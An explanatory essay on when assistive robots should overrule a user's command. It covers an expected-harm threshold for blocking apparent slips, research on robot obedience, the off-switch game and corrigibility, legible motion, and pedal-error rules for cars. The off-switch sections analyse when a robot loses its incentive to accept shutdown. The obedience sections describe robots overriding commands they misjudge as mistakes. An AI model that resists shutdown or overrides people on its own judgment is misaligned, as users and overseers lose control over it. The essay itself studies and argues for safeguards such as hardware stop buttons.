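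## What follows when a robot misjudges, and when should it overrule the person?

A robot that mistakes a slip for a goal helps its user towards something they don't want. Suppose a user is steering an arm towards a cup when their hand jerks left, and the robot infers that they want a glass on that side. It starts pulling the gripper towards the glass, and the user has to notice and push back, which can take a while. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Legible Shared Autonomy* that if two objects lie in much the same direction, the arm's movement doesn't show which one the robot has chosen until late in the reach. Results for the older methods in the Casper study suggest that wrong guesses can leave the user worse off than no help at all.

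If the robot mistakes a goal for a slip, it blocks something the user meant to do. The user then pushes harder or for longer, and the two fight over the arm. The error can also reinforce itself. Suppose the robot starts each meal 99 per cent sure that the user wants the cup, and assumes that 5 per cent of pushes are slips. If the user pushes towards the glass, the robot calculates an 84 per cent chance that the push is a slip, so it blocks the push and records it as a slip. If enough blocked pushes raise the estimated slip rate to 30 per cent, the robot will judge the next deliberate push towards the glass 98 per cent likely to be a slip. A robot should therefore not count a push as a slip merely because it blocked the push.

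Mistaking a wrong belief for a slip does less visible damage. If a user wrongly believes the joystick directions are reversed and the robot knows where they are going, it can reverse every push and the task will go well, but the user won't learn the correct directions. If they then switch to a wheelchair without this software, or if the robot's camera fails, they will steer the wrong way with nothing to correct them. Tan, Koleczek and colleagues (2021), in *On Optimizing Interventions in Shared Autonomy*, mention staff training as a case where an assistant should gradually withdraw its help so that the person learns. A robot that has made the same correction several times in a row could at least tell the user what it is doing.

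### Help that changes the next command

People steer differently when a robot is helping them. In *What Is My Robot Thinking?* (Belsare, Karimi and colleagues, 2026), 25 people used a game controller and a robot arm to put groceries on shelves and sort recycling. In some trials, they saw on a screen or heard from a voice which object the robot had inferred they wanted. The same software inferred the goal and moved the arm in every assisted trial, but with each of the four kinds of feedback, the robot's guess matched the assigned goal more of the time and changed less often, probably because people adjusted their steering once they knew its guess.

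A robot's misjudgment can distort the recordings it learns from. Suppose a user wants the gripper to go straight ahead to the cup, but the robot wrongly pulls it left at 4 centimetres per second. If the user and the robot share control equally, the user must push right at 4 centimetres per second to keep the arm straight. A policy trained on the user's commands would learn to veer to the right of the cup. Training on the arm's actual motion avoids that error, but the robot then partly imitates itself, including any wrong guess the user was too tired to resist.

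Helpful assistance also distorts the recorded data. When Liu and colleagues made a robot arm's guesses easier to see, people's average joystick input fell by 27 per cent. A policy trained only on those inputs might move too weakly or stop short of the object, because the robot had been doing part of the work. Neither experiment involved training a robot on the recordings, so the size of the problem is unknown. A sensible precaution is to record the person's command and the robot's contribution separately, and to include some attempts without assistance.

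### A rule for overruling

Let p be the probability that a command is a slip. If the robot follows the command, it does harm only if the command was a slip, so the expected harm is p times the harm of letting a slip pass. If the robot overrules the command, the expected harm is (1 − p) times the harm of blocking something the person meant. The robot should therefore overrule when:

p × harm of letting a slip pass > (1 − p) × harm of blocking real intent

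Rearranging gives the confidence the robot needs:

p > harm of blocking / (harm of blocking + harm of letting pass)

If wrongly blocking a command is four times as bad as letting a slip pass, the robot needs to be more than 80 per cent sure that a command is a slip before blocking it. In the earlier example of a person who slips 30 per cent of the time, a single "left" had a 79 per cent chance of being a slip, so the robot should let it through.

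The right threshold varies enormously between commands, as some invented costs show.

| Command | Harm of letting a slip pass | Harm of blocking real intent | Overrule above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency stop | 1 | 999 | 99.9% |
| Choice between two foods | 1 | 4 | 80% |
| The same choice, when one food could cause an allergic reaction | 36 | 4 | 10% |

Obeying an accidental emergency stop causes a short pause, while ignoring a real one could injure someone. No model of a person's slips is likely to justify 99.9 per cent confidence that a stop was accidental, so the robot should obey every stop. Overruling a food choice usually does more harm than obeying a mistaken one, because a slip usually means one unwanted mouthful, while a person who can't choose what they eat has lost something important. If the person is allergic to a dish, obeying a mistaken choice of that dish would do more harm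 than overruling it.

The rule doesn't cover mistaken intent, such as when someone deliberately chooses the dangerous dish because they don't know what is in it. Blocking the command would protect them, but the robot should still explain why it did so, and they might have information about their allergy that the robot lacks.

Tan and colleagues use a simpler way to discourage overruling. Their software either loses a fixed number of points each time it replaces a user's action or has a limit on replacements per attempt, after which it must accept whatever the user does. They tested this with simulated users of the video games *Lunar Lander* and *Super Mario Bros.*, assuming that fewer interventions mean a better experience. A limit guarantees the user a maximum number of interventions, but a robot arm could use them up on harmless slips and have none left when the gripper is about to hit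 someone. A fixed penalty is also the same for blocking an emergency stop as for blocking a nudge to the left.

### When does disobedience pay?

The same trade-off appears in theoretical work on whether AI systems should follow orders. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two robots that serve a person who knows what they want but sometimes gives the wrong order. One carries out every order, while the other estimates the person's preferences from all the orders so far and does whatever is best according to that estimate.

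Milli and colleagues prove that a robot that acts on what it has learned about a person's preferences, given a correct model of that person, can always do at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and does better unless the person is perfectly rational. Suppose someone who always wants coffee presses the coffee button on 18 mornings and the tea button by accident on two. The obedient robot brings the wrong drink twice, while a robot that has learned the person's taste could bring coffee every time.

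The less reliable the person, the more the robot eventually gains by disobeying. The robot also takes longer to learn what the person wants, because each order gives it less information. As it learns, it obeys less often, until it follows only the orders that match what it would have chosen itself.

This is a strong argument for overruling people who make many slips, but it depends on the robot having the right model. The proof assumes that the person's preferences never change, so someone who really wanted tea on those two mornings would get coffee. The robot must also be able to represent what the person cares about. Suppose it can carry a cup low, at a middle height or high, and represents the person's taste as a single weight on height. A positive weight favours high and a negative one favours low, but no weight makes the middle height the single best choice. The robot will therefore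 treat an order for the middle height as a mistake, however often the person repeats it.

In simulations, robots whose models lacked some of the features people cared about disobeyed too often and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots whose models had extra, irrelevant features obeyed more than they needed to but still did better than the robot that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend a model with too many features over one with too few.

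They also propose a test for missing features. The robot obeys its first ten orders and checks, for each one, whether it would have followed that order if it had never received any others. With the right features, the answer should nearly always be yes, because some plausible preference will explain almost any single order. If the answer is often no, the robot probably lacks a feature and should go on obeying. In the simulations, this robot did better than one without the test when features were missing, and as well when they weren't. But the test would not expose a joystick that always pulls left, because a preference for things on the left would also explain those orders.

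A robot can allow for such gaps in its model of the person by lowering its confidence that a command is a slip. Suppose the robot calculates a 95 per cent chance of a slip, but there is a 20 per cent chance that its model is wrong. If the model is wrong, the chance of a slip is only 10 per cent. The overall chance is then 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.10, or 78 per cent, which is below the 80 per cent threshold, so the robot should obey. Milli and colleagues similarly conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but should err on the side of obedience for now.

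### The off switch

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, studied whether a robot has reason to let a person switch it off. The robot has a plan whose value to the person, U, it doesn't know for certain. It can carry out the plan at once, switch itself off, or announce the plan and wait. If it waits, the person either lets it continue or switches it off, which is worth zero. The robot's incentive to wait is:

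Δ = E[π(U) × U] − max(E[U], 0)

E is the average over everything the robot considers possible, and π(U) is the probability that the person lets a plan of value U go ahead. The first term is the expected value if the robot waits, and the second is the expected value if it decides alone.

Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that its plan is worth 10 points and thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that it is worth −10. Acting at once is worth 8 points on average. Waiting for the person to approve or stop the plan is worth 9 if they always decide correctly, because they stop the bad plans. If they decide wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 9 − 10e. The robot should then wait only if the person errs less than 10 per cent of the time, which is how often the robot itself would be wrong. If the robot is 99 per cent sure, it should wait only for someone who errs less than 1 per cent of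 the time.

A robot that is confident about the goal and thinks the person makes many errors has little reason to defer. The possible harm matters too. If the plan has a 1 per cent chance of being worth −100 instead of −10, the robot should wait for anyone who errs less than about 9 per cent of the time.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that it would be irresponsible for a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone to offer the child an off switch. They add that this clearly wouldn't apply to an adult with a physical disability, because the toddler's problem is limited reasoning. That distinction is surely right, but the formula doesn't guarantee it. The formula contains only the probability that a person presses the switch, and an adult whose hand often hits it by accident could have the same probability as the child. A robot that sees only the presses might therefore ignore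 both people. The better remedy is to give the adult a switch they can press reliably.

Designers could make the robot less certain about what the person wants, since uncertainty strengthens its incentive to wait. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches the related result that, if the person is not fully rational, a robot will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain about what they want. But adding more uncertainty than the evidence supports makes the robot less useful, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss is greater when the robot has more actions to choose from.

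The robot's incentive to obey shutdown commands is fragile. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives examples in which a programmer's error in the robot's model of human values removes it. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot of this kind will shut down appropriately under certain conditions, one of which is that the person never asks for a shutdown when none is needed. Someone who sometimes hits the button by accident breaks that condition, so the proof no longer applies. Carey suggests looking for systems that obey shutdown commands as long as one small, verified part works correctly. For a robot arm, this could mean a stop button that cuts the power directly, whatever the software has inferred about the user.

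### Asking, slowing down and undoing

The robot can often ask the person what they meant instead of choosing between obeying and overruling them. If the answer is reliable, the only harm is the trouble of answering. In the food-choice example, letting a slip pass does 1 unit of harm and wrongly blocking a command does 4. If a question does 0.2 units, following the command is best when the probability of a slip is below 20 per cent, overruling is best above 95 per cent, and asking is best in between. A question may do much more harm to someone who needs a long time to produce each input. At 0.8 units, asking is never better than the better of the other two options.

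Slowing down when a command might be a slip reduces the harm if it is one, and leaves the decision with the person. It also delays every deliberate command that the robot flags as a possible slip, so a robot that flags commands often will be slow much of the time.

The threshold also changes when actions can be reversed. If the arm can easily put a wrong item back, the harm of letting a slip pass might fall from 1 to 0.25, and the robot should overrule only when the probability of a slip is above 94 per cent. If the person can cancel a block by repeating the command, the harm of blocking might fall from 4 to 1, which lowers the threshold to 50 per cent. But a tremor could repeat the command by accident, and a tired user may give up rather than repeat it.

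Handing back control suits a person whose goal the robot doesn't recognise, but not one with a bad tremor.

### Showing what the robot has inferred

All of these remedies work better if the person can tell what the robot is trying to do. Liu and colleagues made the arm's own movement carry this information. Their robot scores each possible movement by how clearly it points to one goal:

legibility = log P(movement | inferred goal) − log P(movement | most similar other goal)

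The probabilities come from the noisily rational model and describe, for each object, how likely a person who wanted it would be to make that movement. If a movement is equally likely for the cup and the glass, its legibility is zero. If it is three times as likely for the cup, its legibility is about 1.1. The robot balances this score against the distance left to the goal, so it may swing slightly to the right on its way to the cup to show that it isn't going to the glass.

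In a simulation, 20 people steered a dot towards one of two targets that were close together. Halfway through, the program paused and asked whether the robot had understood them and which target it had inferred.

| Assistance | Said the robot had understood | Named the robot's target correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 38% | 54% |
| Medium legibility | 96% | 96% |
| High legibility | 99% | 99% |

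With standard assistance, people named the target correctly only slightly more than half the time. They found high legibility more intuitive than medium legibility, but rated their collaboration with the robot about the same under both, and some found high legibility too assertive.

Fifteen people then used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. With legible motion, they rated the robot's intuitiveness at 8.3 out of 10, up from 5.1. They also used the joystick less, but the movements were slower, taking 11.1 seconds on average instead of 9.9.

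Liu and colleagues did not test what happens when the robot is confident and wrong. They warn that legible motion could then make the wrong guess easier to see and harder to resist, because the robot takes more control as its confidence rises. With the simulation's settings, its share of control could reach 80 per cent close to the target. The arm also keeps moving when the user lets go of the stick. This saves effort if the guess is right, but it means that a user who wants the arm to stop can't stop it by letting go.

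A display does not change the arm's path. In the experiment by Belsare and colleagues, a single box drawn around the inferred object did about as well as showing the robot's confidence in every object, and spoken messages also helped. Preferences depended on the task. For shelving, 52 per cent of people preferred the full display, and nobody chose the detailed spoken version. For the more cluttered recycling task, 48 per cent preferred the single box and only 16 per cent the full display.

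Feedback made people trust the robot more in only one case, the single box in the recycling task, where the average rating rose from 4.6 to 5.5 out of 7. The lack of a gain elsewhere isn't necessarily a failure, because a display that reveals a bad guess ought to lower trust at that moment, and the person can then correct the robot sooner.

### How much control do disabled users want?

The harm of blocking a command depends partly on how much the person values being in charge, which varies from person to person. *Control Without Control* (Gupta, Puthuveetil and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research showing that people with mobility impairments do not always prefer a more autonomous robot. Their preferences depend on comfort, the situation and whether they can predict what the robot will do. For example, the two people with spinal cord injuries who tested Nejati Javaremi and colleagues'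 system found it obstructive even though it eliminated their collisions.

Gupta and colleagues argue that people can feel in control without giving commands. They analysed comments from people who had tried two feeding robots. The first used sensors in a pair of glasses to detect chewing and speech, and waited until the person seemed ready for the next bite. The second adjusted its speed and distance to the person's facial expressions, head movements and gaze. Feeling in control came up in 11 of 15 comments about how intuitive and responsive the first robot was, and in 13 of 15 such comments about the second. But people felt less in control when the first robot misjudged. One person said it sometimes missed that they were still chewing, so they had to keep watching it.

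Only two of the 43 participants had motor impairments, and some of the researchers had helped to build the robots. A person who eats with a robot's help once in a study may accept things that would annoy them three times a day. The evidence is too limited to set one level of control for all disabled users. It makes more sense to let each person set the penalties in the overruling rule and vary them by task. Timing and choice may matter a great deal to them when eating, while they may just want the wheelchair parked.

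### Cars that suppress a mistaken press of the accelerator

Some cars already overrule drivers who make one kind of slip, hitting the accelerator when they mean to brake. These drivers may press harder as the car speeds up because they believe their foot is on the brake, so a long, firm press is not good evidence that they meant to accelerate. UN News' *Road safety gets a boost with new UN fix for 'pedal error'* reports that older drivers in Japan are eight times more likely than other generations to press the wrong pedal, which led Japan to propose an international rule. The UN Treaty Collection's *United Nations Regulation No. 175* lists 59 parties to the rule, which came into force on 23 June 2025.

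Japan's transport ministry, MLIT, describes the test in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置に関する国際基準の概要* (an overview of the standard). The car stands still 1 metre or 1.5 metres from an obstacle, and the driver presses the accelerator to the floor. The car passes if it either misses the obstacle or hits it at no more than 8 kilometres per hour and at least 30 per cent slower than it would have been going with no obstacle. For example, a car that would otherwise reach 10 kilometres per hour must be doing 7 or less. The system must show the driver a visual warning, and the car must indicate when the system is off.

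Japan will require the system in new automatic passenger car models from September 2028, and in imported ones a year later. In January 2026 the transport ministry (MLIT) announced a stricter version in *ペダル踏み間違い時加速抑制装置の基準を強化します！*. It adds light trucks, requires the system to detect pedestrians as well as vehicles and walls, and covers cars creeping forward with the brake released. It applies to new models from September 2030 and to models already in production from September 2032. South Korea's requirement for new cars begins in 2029 (Asia Business Daily, *Mandatory Pedal Misoperation Prevention Devices for New Cars Starting in 2029*), and Financial News (2026) describes a Korean standard for devices that owners can add to older cars.

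This is acceptable under the overruling rule because hardly anyone wants to accelerate at full power towards a wall a metre away, so the press is very likely a slip. Wrongly blocking it usually delays the driver by a few seconds, while letting a slip through could kill someone. The car can apply the rule without inferring where the driver wants to go, because accelerating at the wall would be a bad way to get almost anywhere.

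The same narrow trigger makes the system miss many real accidents. TRL's *Pedal Misapplication Study* found that about 49 per cent of pedal errors in a sample of British crashes happened as the driver first set off. The rest happened later. Canada's transport department examined recorded data from 14 crashes caused by pedal errors. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ACPE* (2026), the UN rule would not have required the system to step in during any of them. According to a UN working party's report posted on GlobalAutoRegs, the rule would have required it to step in during "only a few".

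Canada plans to study obstacles more than 1.5 metres away, and how fast and how far drivers press the pedal. It also plans to develop tests for false alarms, which become more likely as the conditions that trigger the system broaden. For example, a driver 10 metres behind another car may have a good reason to accelerate hard, such as overtaking.

Foot movement could help separate the two cases. *Research on Pedal Operation Characteristics for Detecting Pedal Misapplication* used a driving simulator to compare how drivers press the two pedals in normal driving. If they usually press the brake faster or harder, a press on the accelerator that looks like braking is probably a slip. But a driver who accelerates suddenly to get out of another vehicle's way may press just as fast, and blocking that press could cause a crash.
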